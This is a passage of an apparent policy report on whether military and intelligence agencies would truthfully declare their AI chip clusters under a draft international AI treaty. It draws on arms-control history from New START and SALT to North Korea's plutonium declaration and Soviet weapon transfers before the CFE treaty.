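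Their finding is a more direct warning about the MIRI draft's unfiltered sharing. The draft relies on national intelligence services to help find undeclared clusters. But if the CIA told the inspectorate about a hidden cluster in China, Article X would require the inspectorate to pass the tip to China. The CIA would therefore probably keep the tip to itself, and the inspectorate would lose one of its best ways of catching cheaters.

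The UN tried to fix this problem in December 1999 by replacing UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, so the reform never had a long test. The MIRI draft is closer to the UNSCOM model. It has governments carry out inspections with their own capabilities, including their intelligence services, so an agency would often be right to suspect that the inspectors were intelligence officers.

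## What would an agency gain by declaring?

An agency that let foreign intelligence officers into its buildings would want something in return. The most obvious benefit is a look at its rival's clusters. Its government could also keep buying AI chips, and the agency would avoid the trouble that follows when someone discovers a hidden cluster. It might also learn from the register about private and allied clusters that it can't see now.

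The evidence on reciprocal visibility comes from nuclear weapons, and much of the rest is inference from the text of the MIRI draft.

### What the United States and Russia showed each other

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Twice a year, each country told the other how many warheads it had at each missile and submarine base. It also gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier and reported any change in its location or status, usually within a few days. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 of these notifications, nearly six a day for twelve years.

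When New START inspectors arrived at a base, the host told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads to check. They could do this only ten times a year, but the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) argues that the risk of being caught could deter false declarations.

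In 2010 General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, urged the Senate to approve New START. START I had expired the previous December, and its inspections had ended with it. In June Chilton warned that without the new treaty the United States would "rapidly lose insight" into Russian forces, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Consequences of Failure to Ratify New START* (2010). In July he warned of losing "some of our insight" in his *Statement of General Kevin P. Chilton* (2010). Both times he said that planning would cost more, commanders would have to base their own needs on worst-case guesses about Russia, and scarce intelligence resources would have to go to watching Russian missiles.

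Chilton was defending a treaty his president had signed, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But Russia's suspension of the treaty later tested his prediction. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on February 28, 2023. The United States then withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications.

After nearly two years without Russian data, the U.S. State Department still had high confidence that Russia hadn't gone far above the warhead limit, but it couldn't say whether Russia was slightly above it. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Six months earlier the figure had been 1,474, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Another increase of that size could have taken Russia over the limit without the United States being sure.

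So Chilton was partly right. The United States lost detail but kept the overall picture, and the State Department didn't conclude that Russia's noncompliance threatened national security.

By the time the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, the two countries were exchanging little information, so its expiry mainly ended the limit itself. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the two governments weren't talking, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). It is too early to tell whether either country is buying more weapons because it knows less about the other.

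### The missile gap

The best-known example of the harm ignorance can do is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and American intelligence had to guess how many more it was building. U-2 spy planes photographed only parts of the country, and the flights ended after Soviet forces shot down a plane in May 1960.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
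|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 by 1960, and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 launchers |

The 1958 figures described what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians treated them as a forecast. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, although the gap was in America's favor. The United States had agreed to put shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, and it was speeding up its own long-range programs. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

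The bad estimates don't explain all of this. Kennedy accelerated the missile programs in 1961 after his defense secretary told reporters there was no gap. Once a buildup has money and supporters, better information may not stop it.

A declaration from Moscow might not have helped either. If Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had announced in 1959 that he had hardly any missiles, few people in Washington would have believed him without inspections. Analysts corrected the estimates largely by using satellite photographs, which were first taken in August 1960.

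The same mistake could cost billions of dollars with AI chips. Suppose American analysts thought the PLA had between 50,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 per chip, matching the higher figure would cost $14 billion more than matching the lower one. If the PLA declared 50,000 and inspectors confirmed them, cautious analysts might add 20,000 for hidden clusters. Planning for 70,000 instead of 500,000 would still save about $13 billion, so even an incomplete register could be useful.

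The comparison with missiles probably exaggerates the saving, though. A country builds intercontinental missiles mainly because its rival has them. An army can use AI chips to plan supply routes or sort satellite images whatever its rival has, so it might buy most of the chips anyway.

### Can't intelligence agencies see the clusters already?

An intelligence chief might object that the register would mostly list sites the agency already knows about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The State Department's confidence about large Russian violations also supports the objection, as does experience from the pandemic, when inspections stopped but the United States and Russia still exchanged data. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* judged that notifications and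 national technical means had been adequate during that period.

But a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show which chips are inside, just as a photograph of a missile silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile. The U.S. State Department says that New START's verification measures provided information that national technical means, such as satellites, couldn't provide on their own.

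A register would also help an agency decide where to look. Suppose analysts had a list of 400 buildings in a rival country that might be data centers, and the register accounted for 360 of them. They could spend most of their time on the other 40. This is the reverse of Chilton's problem, in which losing a treaty ties up scarce satellites and analysts.

Declarations also let an agency check its own methods. If its analysts had estimated from the power supply that a site held 12,000 chips and inspectors counted 20,000, the analysts would know their method was wrong. They could then correct it and use it on countries that hadn't signed the treaty.

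Information from a treaty is also easier to use in public. A government can show it to allies or confront a rival with it without exposing its own spies and satellites, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. They say that information from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, was critical to the US response to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014, even though the United States already had concerns about Russia's compliance with the treaty.

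However, a register can mislead. If 360 entries prove accurate, analysts may look less carefully for a site that was never declared. The Washington Times (2010) reported that a US intelligence estimate questioned whether anyone could detect Russian cheating, even with the inspections planned under New START.

An agency has probably photographed a rival's 100,000-chip site many times, so it would learn less from a declaration of that site than from a declaration of a cluster of a few hundred chips. But the small clusters are the ones a rival could most safely leave out.

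### Access to chips

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, has warned that a shortfall in military computing "could be catastrophic" (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). The MIRI draft would use armies' dependence on computing to get countries to join, by allowing only parties to the agreement to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Sales between parties would normally go ahead, with the inspectorate tracking them, while sales to anyone else would normally be refused. A country outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips in a member's data center, but few armies would want to depend on that, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban it too.

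This incentive should work best on countries that have ambitious armed forces but make no advanced chips. It offers little to the Pentagon, which can already buy from Nvidia.

China is in between. It has an emerging chip industry, so exclusion wouldn't leave its military without chips. But American export controls now keep it from buying many of the best chips, so it could gain a lot from a presumption that sales will go ahead. Sales still wouldn't be guaranteed, because the United States could veto the inspectorate's decisions. The United States would also have to give up export controls it has spent years tightening.

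Access rewards a government for joining, but it doesn't necessarily reward an agency for listing everything. A country that declared 95 percent of its chips could keep buying more as long as nobody found the rest. The hidden clusters would slowly shrink, though. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and the agency couldn't replace them, a cluster of 1,000 would have about 770 left after five years. The remaining chips would also go out of date, but more slowly than chips do now, because the draft bans research into better ones.

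The draft treaty's withdrawal rules could encourage countries to hide clusters. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A general who thought the treaty might collapse could want to keep some clusters secret in case it did.

### Avoiding suspicion and penalties

Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to clarify. If the suspicious building was on the register, the agency could point to the entry and perhaps to past inspection results. If it wasn't, the agency would have five days to admit the violation or invent an explanation.

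If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. An agency that secretly trained a large model to translate intercepted calls would have to overcome that presumption.

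These penalties threaten some countries much more than others. The United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, so the real penalty for either would be the other's response.

History suggests that the response to a violation could be mild. Egel and Vaynman explain that the usual punishment for cheating on an arms treaty is to break it in return or leave, which means the injured side loses the agreement too. In the 1980s the United States knew that a Soviet radar in Siberia violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it stayed in the treaty and negotiated new ones. Weaker countries can't count on such patience. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for its nuclear violations while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in force.

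Refusing to declare can hurt an agency even if nobody proves a violation. Russia said it was keeping to New START's warhead limit after 2023, but it wouldn't provide the data, so the United States wouldn't certify that it had complied. Russia also lost the detailed American data. An agency that refused on principle to declare its clusters could end up in the same position, even if it had little to hide.

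### A view of private and allied clusters

A defense ministry knows which cloud companies it has hired, but it may not know what chips other companies own or where they keep them. That could matter in a war, when the ministry might want to borrow commercial chips or know which data centers need air defenses.

To complete the register, each government would have to find every covered cluster on its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that a government could require owners to report their clusters, check distributors' sales records and interview technicians who know how to build data centers. The ministry might also learn of clusters that its own commands had forgotten to report.

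A government could do all this with a domestic law, so it isn't a strong reason to sign a treaty. A domestic law wouldn't cover allies' clusters, though. Under the treaty, American intelligence agencies would get the entries for Britain, Japan and every other member, but so would China's. The Pentagon might rather not know about some of Japan's clusters than have China learn about them too.

### What an agency could get without declaring everything

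An agency would still get most of these benefits if it declared its large clusters and hid a small one:

| Benefit | Would it still get this while hiding a small cluster? |
|---|---|
| A view of the rival's register | Yes, unless someone found the cluster |
| Access to new chips | Yes, but not for the hidden cluster |
| Freedom from suspicion and penalties | No, the risk would remain |
| A view of private and allied clusters | Yes |

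Seeing the rival's clusters may be the best reason to join, but it gives an agency little reason to list its last 24 chips. The main incentive to list those has to be the threat of being caught. The rival's agencies can make the same calculation, which makes their register less informative too.

### Who gains most?

Two countries that exchange the same kind of list don't reveal the same amount of new information. In 2023 the United States published its March warhead total of 1,419 after Russia had stopped sending its own, and listed Russia's as "Not provided". Anyone can read the Pentagon's request for AI data centers, while outsiders have to guess how much of China's AI computing belongs to its military. Washington would therefore probably learn more than Beijing from an exchange of registers.

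In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev saw it as a plan for spying. The United States was already much easier to observe, so the Soviet Union would have given up more. According to Egel and Vaynman, Soviet leaders also feared that openness would make their own citizens doubt the system. Soviet leaders became less attached to secrecy in the mid-1980s, which helped make intrusive inspections possible.

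Openness matters less for intelligence agencies, which are secretive everywhere. The NSA wouldn't volunteer its water records, so it might feel it was giving up about as much by declaring as its Chinese counterpart. But an American agency is more likely to have its secrets exposed by a newspaper or a congressional committee. Perkovich suggests in *No Losers* that states without opposition parties, independent organizations or a free press may find cheating less risky. An open state may therefore have more to gain from declaring a cluster that would probably be exposed anyway, and more reason to worry that its rival won't do the same.

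What an agency gains by declaring also depends on who is ahead. A leader that declares its clusters reveals its lead, which might discourage the rival or make it hurry but isn't embarrassing. In return, the leader gets early warning if the rival starts to catch up. A laggard has to reveal how far behind it is. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and an honest declaration would have ended the bluff. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that a nuclear crisis over Ukraine might convince Russian officials that American uncertainty about their arsenal is useful.

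A laggard that bluffs can provoke the leader into building more, as Khrushchev did. If it showed its real numbers instead, it might face a smaller buildup. It would also learn the true size of the leader's lead, which might be smaller than it had prepared for.

China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. If China also thinks it has fewer military AI chips than the United States, it could make the same argument against an AI register.

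Other countries would get a worse deal than either, since they would reveal more about their own clusters than they learned about anyone else's. They would join mainly to keep buying chips and avoid penalties.

The United States is more open than China and probably ahead in AI computing, and for both reasons China would give up more if the two countries filed identical registers. China would probably want something extra for signing, and the most obvious thing the United States could offer is the chips it now refuses to sell to China.

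## Who inside a government decides, and whose interests count?

If the United States sold China advanced chips in return for a register of AI clusters, Chinese technology companies would probably buy most of the chips, while the officers who run secret clusters would do much of the disclosing. China as a whole could gain from the deal even if those officers lost by it, and the register's completeness would depend on what they chose to disclose.

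No government is known to have settled an internal argument over whether to declare or conceal AI clusters. Most of the evidence comes from American and Soviet disputes about nuclear and chemical weapons.

### What each office would gain or lose

| Who | What a declaration offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the cluster | Little, unless money or chips come with it | Inspections, paperwork, less freedom to move or use the chips |
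| Intelligence analysts | The rival's register | Exposure of some of their own computers |
| Counterintelligence staff | Almost nothing | Blame for any leak |
| Diplomats | An agreement | Embarrassment if the list turns out to be false |
| Head of government | Credit for the treaty, fewer surprises from the rival | A fight with the military |
| Legislature | A better view of what it pays for | Blame for approving a bad treaty |

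The operator has the weakest reason to cooperate. A colonel who runs 300 chips on an air base would have to deal with the inspectors but would probably never see the rival's register, which would go to analysts elsewhere. Counterintelligence officers are in a similar position. They are unlikely to win promotion because a treaty revealed a Chinese cluster, but a leak during an inspection could end their careers.

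Some agencies would argue internally about whether to exchange lists of AI clusters with China. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and also protects the US government's most sensitive networks, so its director would hear from staff who wanted China's list and from staff who feared handing over the American one.

An agency may also worry about its own legislature. A congressional committee that saw the monitoring data might ask why a cluster it had funded sat idle.

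### The theory of bureaucratic politics

The political scientist Graham Allison popularized this view of governments with *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis. Allison argued that what looks like one government's choice often results from bargaining between officials who see different parts of a problem, or from organizations following their usual routines. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, added in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that an organization judges proposals by how they affect its budget, its independence and its idea of its main job.

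If that is right, an agency will object most to declaring the computers closest to its main job. A navy might readily declare a cluster used to schedule ship repairs but resist declaring one of the same size used to track submarines.

There are good objections to the theory. Stephen Krasner pointed out in 1972 that presidents choose many of the officials who do the bargaining and can overrule them. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American disputes over treaties with Moscow were really about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much it would matter. They add that if inspections had put no secrets at risk, everyone could have accepted whatever level of inspection the most suspicious faction wanted.

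A 1984 dispute over the planned chemical weapons treaty doesn't fit the simple version of the theory either. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's civilian leadership, wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, opposed this, and so did the intelligence agencies and the State Department. They didn't want to propose something the United States couldn't accept itself.

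One possible explanation is that the civilians expected Moscow to refuse. Coe and Vaynman note that Washington sometimes proposed inspections insincerely because it expected a refusal. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker ones. An agency that publicly supports strict inspection of AI clusters may therefore be counting on its rival to refuse.

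### Soviet officers and their own diplomats

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. Allison (1974), in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, describes a session at which Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation and had been a deputy foreign minister for a decade, forgot whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger. General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him, and later asked an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware so specifically, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues."

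Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the talks, described the same problem at a conference in 1994. According to the transcript by Savranskaya and Welch, in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, he said that Soviet negotiators waited for the Americans to offer figures for Soviet weapons and then agreed or adjusted them. They also used American names for the weapons. In another part of the discussion, published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin recalled using the Western name "Backfire" for a Soviet bomber in his telegrams to Moscow, because the Russian name was secret. He once asked whether diplomats involved in the talks could visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers, but they couldn't.

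The SALT II treaty of 1979 came with a Soviet statement listing 2,504 missile launchers and heavy bombers, so Dobrynin exaggerated when he said the Soviet side never gave a figure. But the statement came only after nearly a decade of talks.

Tsypkin (1990), in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, a study for the Pentagon, attributes Soviet military secrecy to habit and self-interest. In the late 1930s Stalin's police accused tens of thousands of officers of spying for foreigners, and later generations learned that it was safest to disclose nothing. Secrecy also hid mismanagement and favoritism. Coe and Vaynman doubt that habit explains Soviet policy. They point out that in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to lose. Both accounts could be right, since leaders may have weighed the risks of disclosure while their officers acted out of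 habit.

The diplomats negotiated badly as a result. Dobrynin said that they didn't know the real military balance, so they gave the same answers to the same questions. A foreign ministry in that position could also sign a false register of AI clusters in good faith, because it would have no way to check what the army had told it. In 1989, the Soviet foreign minister finally admitted that the country's Siberian radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Tsypkin found that none of the Soviet confessions of past deception in this period came from the military.

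The Soviet method might still be a useful way to start. Each side could present an estimate of the other's military clusters and ask for corrections, which a nervous agency might find easier than writing a list from scratch. But the estimate would show the agency which sites its rival had failed to find, and the agency would be tempted to confirm a count that was too low.

### What the Joint Chiefs got in 1963

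In July 1963, as Averell Harriman prepared to negotiate a nuclear test ban in Moscow, several of the Joint Chiefs privately opposed it. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007) quotes a tape of a White House meeting on July 9. President Kennedy was afraid that the Chiefs would meet and formally call the ban a threat, and that their view would leak while Harriman was in Moscow. He didn't mind them testifying later.

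The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected mainly to a ban on all nuclear tests. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) repeated their earlier conclusion that such a ban would be incompatible with national security without adequate on-site checks. Negotiators couldn't agree on how to monitor underground tests, so the treaty signed on August 5 banned only tests in the air, in space and under water.

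A week later the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* accepted the treaty, with conditions. The Chiefs thought it would stop the United States from catching up with the Soviet Union in very large bombs. They judged that this loss was tolerable because the treaty might divide China from the Soviet Union and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. What worried them most was that the West would relax. They asked for four safeguards, whose later history the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* traces:

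| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| An aggressive program of underground tests | Continued until 1992 |
| Modern nuclear weapons laboratories | Kept in later versions of the safeguards |
| Readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere | President Ford weakened it in 1976, and Congress barred funding for it in 1993 |
| Better detection of foreign tests and violations | Divided in 1990 into separate safeguards for monitoring and intelligence |

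Kennedy (1963) turned these into presidential promises in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Kennedy made large concessions to win the Chiefs' consent. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,050 nuclear tests after the treaty, so although the ban cut radioactive fallout, it did little to slow weapons development. But Kennedy might not have got a treaty without the safeguards. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements have let people with quite different aims support the same text. The test ban seems to fit, since it gave Kennedy a step toward easing tensions while letting the Chiefs continue testing.

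A defense ministry asked to declare its AI clusters could make similar demands, such as guaranteed money for permitted clusters, the ability to restart large training runs if the treaty collapsed, and more satellites and analysts to find hidden sites abroad. The extra intelligence work would fit easily with the MIRI draft, but the ability to restart training would not, because the draft requires a country to give up its covered clusters when it withdraws.

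### Presidents and the Senate

A president can sometimes keep the agencies out of negotiations. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, made an offer on missile defenses to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, through a private channel. Senior American security officials didn't know these talks existed, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. This wouldn't work for a register of AI clusters, because the president would need the agencies' help to list their clusters.

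Agencies can also pressure a president into seeking less than he wants. President Carter wanted a permanent ban on all nuclear tests, but in May 1978 he told his negotiators to seek a ban of no more than five years. Leonard (2017) cites accounts from the 1980s that emphasize the role in this change of the Energy Department and the Joint Chiefs, which were responsible for testing.

In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a few senators can demand concessions in return for their support. An oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes a deal in which Senator Henry Jackson supported the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly in return for choosing the Joint Chiefs' next representative at the arms talks. That representative, General Edward Rowny, resigned in 1979 and campaigned against SALT II.

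Military support doesn't guarantee ratification. In 1999 the Joint Chiefs backed a complete test ban with a new set of safeguards, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48.

### National security exclusions

An agency can ask for an exemption instead of money. In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary nuclear inspections do. It signed partly to answer complaints that inspections burdened only countries without nuclear weapons. The US agreement follows the standard text but adds a national security exclusion, which lets the United States exclude activities of "direct national security significance" and any related places and information.

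American agencies review the draft declaration required by the US Additional Protocol and remove what they consider sensitive before it goes to the IAEA. The United States alone decides what to remove, and inspectors can't overrule it. The government can also insist on managed access at the sites it does declare. Even with these protections, the protocol took more than ten years to enter into force.

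The exclusion does little harm to the IAEA's work, because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and the inspectors aren't there to find them. Under an AI treaty, however, inspectors would be looking in large part for military clusters. If Washington and Beijing both used such a clause, each would have a register of only the other's civilian clusters. A cap on the excluded chips would limit the damage, but inspectors would struggle to check that an agency had stayed under it.

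The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the US president refuse any chemical inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such right, so a president who used this power would comply with American law but break the treaty. No president is publicly known to have used it.

The law may do harm anyway, because any other member that wants to turn inspectors away can cite it. The Senate made this worse by requiring that samples taken in the United States stay in the country for analysis. Congress could pass similar laws for AI clusters after an agreement had been negotiated, and China would have to decide whether to trust a president not to use them. A negotiated exclusion at least warns the other side beforehand that the list of declared sites is incomplete.

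### Why an order to disclose takes time

Even after a president has signed the treaty and the Senate has approved it, the Pentagon might need consent from others to complete the register it must submit within 120 days. Under the US classification order of 2009, an agency that produces a secret can mark it so that nobody else may pass it on without permission, which is called originator control. If the Air Force ran a cluster on NSA software to process intercepts supplied by Britain, it might need consent from the NSA and the British government before revealing the site's purpose. Even disclosing the address could be a problem if it pointed to the British connection.

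The same order allows officials to classify a compilation of facts even if each fact is not secret on its own. A purchase of 200 chips might appear in a public contract, but a list of every such purchase, with addresses, could be top secret.

Some clusters may belong to special access programs, which only a short list of people know about. The official compiling the register could write to every office on a base and still miss such a cluster, because a commander who had never heard of a program in the same building would honestly reply "none."

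Governments can be slow to release even a single number. The Defense and Energy Departments must act jointly to declassify the size of the US nuclear stockpile. The government published the total in 2010, refused to release an updated one in 2019 and published it again in 2021. Relations between governments can add to the delay. In September 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange data on their stocks of warheads and nuclear material. The two countries first needed a formal agreement to protect the secrets, and Russia broke off talks on it in 1995.

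The Soviet Union had a worse version of this problem. The general in charge of military maps was defending the secrecy of some 18th-century maps. At the same time, a research program recommended that officials presume information to be open unless there was a reason to hide it, and put the state's interests above those of any one agency. But Tsypkin explains that the government couldn't apply the recommendations consistently because it had no law on state secrets.

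An American president has the authority to overrule the agencies and release almost any of this, but has to know what to ask for. In China the decision would probably rest with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces and that Xi Jinping chairs. The foreign ministry has no authority over the armed forces, and even the defense ministry doesn't command troops. Xi could presumably order a full declaration faster than an American president could obtain one. But he has removed many senior officers since 2023, and if Tsypkin is right about what Stalin's purges taught Soviet officers, the remaining officers may volunteer very little.

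### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. A year later the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump has been open to some verification, though. He proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons the day before Kratsios spoke.

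China speaks more favorably of international rules than the United States does. In July 2025 it proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and its arms control white paper that November called for restraint in military uses. But China has long argued that openness about nuclear intentions matters more than openness about numbers of weapons, and a register of chips would consist mostly of numbers. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, both China and the United States declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI that about a third of the attending governments supported.

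None of these statements is about declaring military AI clusters, and most came from political leaders and diplomats, whose interests differ from those of the people who run the clusters. The agencies might not take a formal position until they have a draft to object to. The Joint Chiefs, for example, gave their final judgment on the 1963 test ban a week after the ministers had signed it.

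## What have states done when treaties asked them to declare secret programs?

What agencies say about a treaty that doesn't exist yet may not predict what they would do under one. Earlier treaties show what states with secret weapons programs did when required to declare the weapons or give them up. Of the five cases, one ended in a complete declaration, and the others include a partial list, a lie and a legal dodge. All five concern weapons, so they are evidence about AI clusters only by analogy.

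### South Africa's honest list

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered engineers to take them apart, and in July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then had to declare all its nuclear material, and the plants that handled it, to the IAEA. The list it submitted that October included the enriched uranium from the bombs but didn't mention the bombs. This didn't break any rules, because new members don't have to declare how they used their material in the past.

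Inspectors still had to work out whether the list was complete. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much bomb-grade uranium it could have made, and compared the result with the declared amount. At first the two figures differed enough that some material could have been hidden. The gap closed as inspectors learned more about the uranium left in the plant's waste.

On March 24, 1993, with foreign suspicion growing, de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. He invited inspectors to visit any site they asked to see, and the IAEA found no sign that anything was missing from the declaration. South Africa had shredded thousands of technical documents about the weapons but kept the plant's production records, which mattered more.

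South Africa's bombs had lost most of their purpose by then. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent, and the South African government wanted to end its isolation. Many observers suspect that it also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. South Africa was less frank about Project Coast, its chemical and biological weapons program, and in 1994 American and British diplomats pressed it to disclose more.

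An agency could copy the 1991 approach by listing every chip truthfully without saying what the chips had done before the treaty, since the register in the MIRI draft wouldn't require that information.

### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes.

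Inspectors tested North Korea's declaration with samples from the Yongbyon nuclear site. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. There are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of remaining plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two years and 16 after three. The North Korean samples had several different ages, which suggested that technicians had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same work.

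American satellite photographs showed two places near the reactor where North Korea seemed to have hidden more waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty. No outsider ever established how much plutonium North Korea had kept back, though American intelligence agencies thought it could be enough for one or two bombs.

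North Korea had reasons to sign. It was losing Soviet support, and the United States had just withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea and canceled that year's large military exercise there. North Korea probably also underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from a small sample of dust. It made a similar mistake in 2008, when it handed over about 18,000 pages of reactor records to support a later declaration. American scientists reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper, although North Korea denied having an enrichment program.

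North Korea's 1992 declaration gave inspectors a date and a quantity to check. If the country had stayed out of the inspection system, inspectors would have had neither a claim to check nor samples to check it against. A false entry on an AI register could be similarly risky for an agency, but only if inspectors could test it.

### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors to check compliance. In 1975, when the convention took effect, the Soviet Union told other members that it had no such weapons. It was in fact expanding its program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian drug and vaccine research. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

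The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that believable. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

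Foreign governments got their first insider's account of Biopreparat in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts kept them away from much of the equipment. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Russia later backed away from the admission, and foreign inspectors have never seen inside its main military biological laboratories.

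Soviet leaders gave up little by signing, since no one could check on them. Many officials also believed that the United States had secretly kept its own program, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and saw that they were no longer making weapons. He left Biopreparat soon afterward and defected in 1992. His account is evidence that letting each side see the other's sites can change an insider's mind, although some of his colleagues on the same tour reported that the Americans were still cheating.

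If a treaty relied on insiders to report hidden AI clusters, it might take years for anyone to come forward. It took 14 years for anyone senior to speak up about a secret program with a staff the size of a town.

### Moving the weapons before the count

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each party had to list what it had in that area and destroy anything above its limit. According to Western estimates, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 weapons, including around 16,000 tanks, east of the Urals before the treaty was signed that November.

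The move was legal because the treaty didn't apply yet and would never apply to Siberia. The Soviet Union didn't hide it very well, since satellites could follow it and Soviet officials discussed it with Western governments. Soviet generals wanted to keep good equipment from being scrapped while they were losing their allies in Eastern Europe. They also transferred several army divisions to coastal defense under the navy and argued that the treaty no longer covered the divisions' weapons.

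Western governments objected and held up ratification. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the coastal units and promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals, but it kept most of what it had moved there.

This is the easiest of the five cases to imagine with AI chips. An agency that saw a treaty coming could lend its chips to a country that wasn't going to join, then truthfully declare that it had none. Thirty racks of recent Nvidia chips, holding more than 2,000 chips, weigh about as much as one T-72 tank. But unlike tanks, which can be left in a field, chips need power and cooling when they arrive.

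### Syria's 1,300 tonnes

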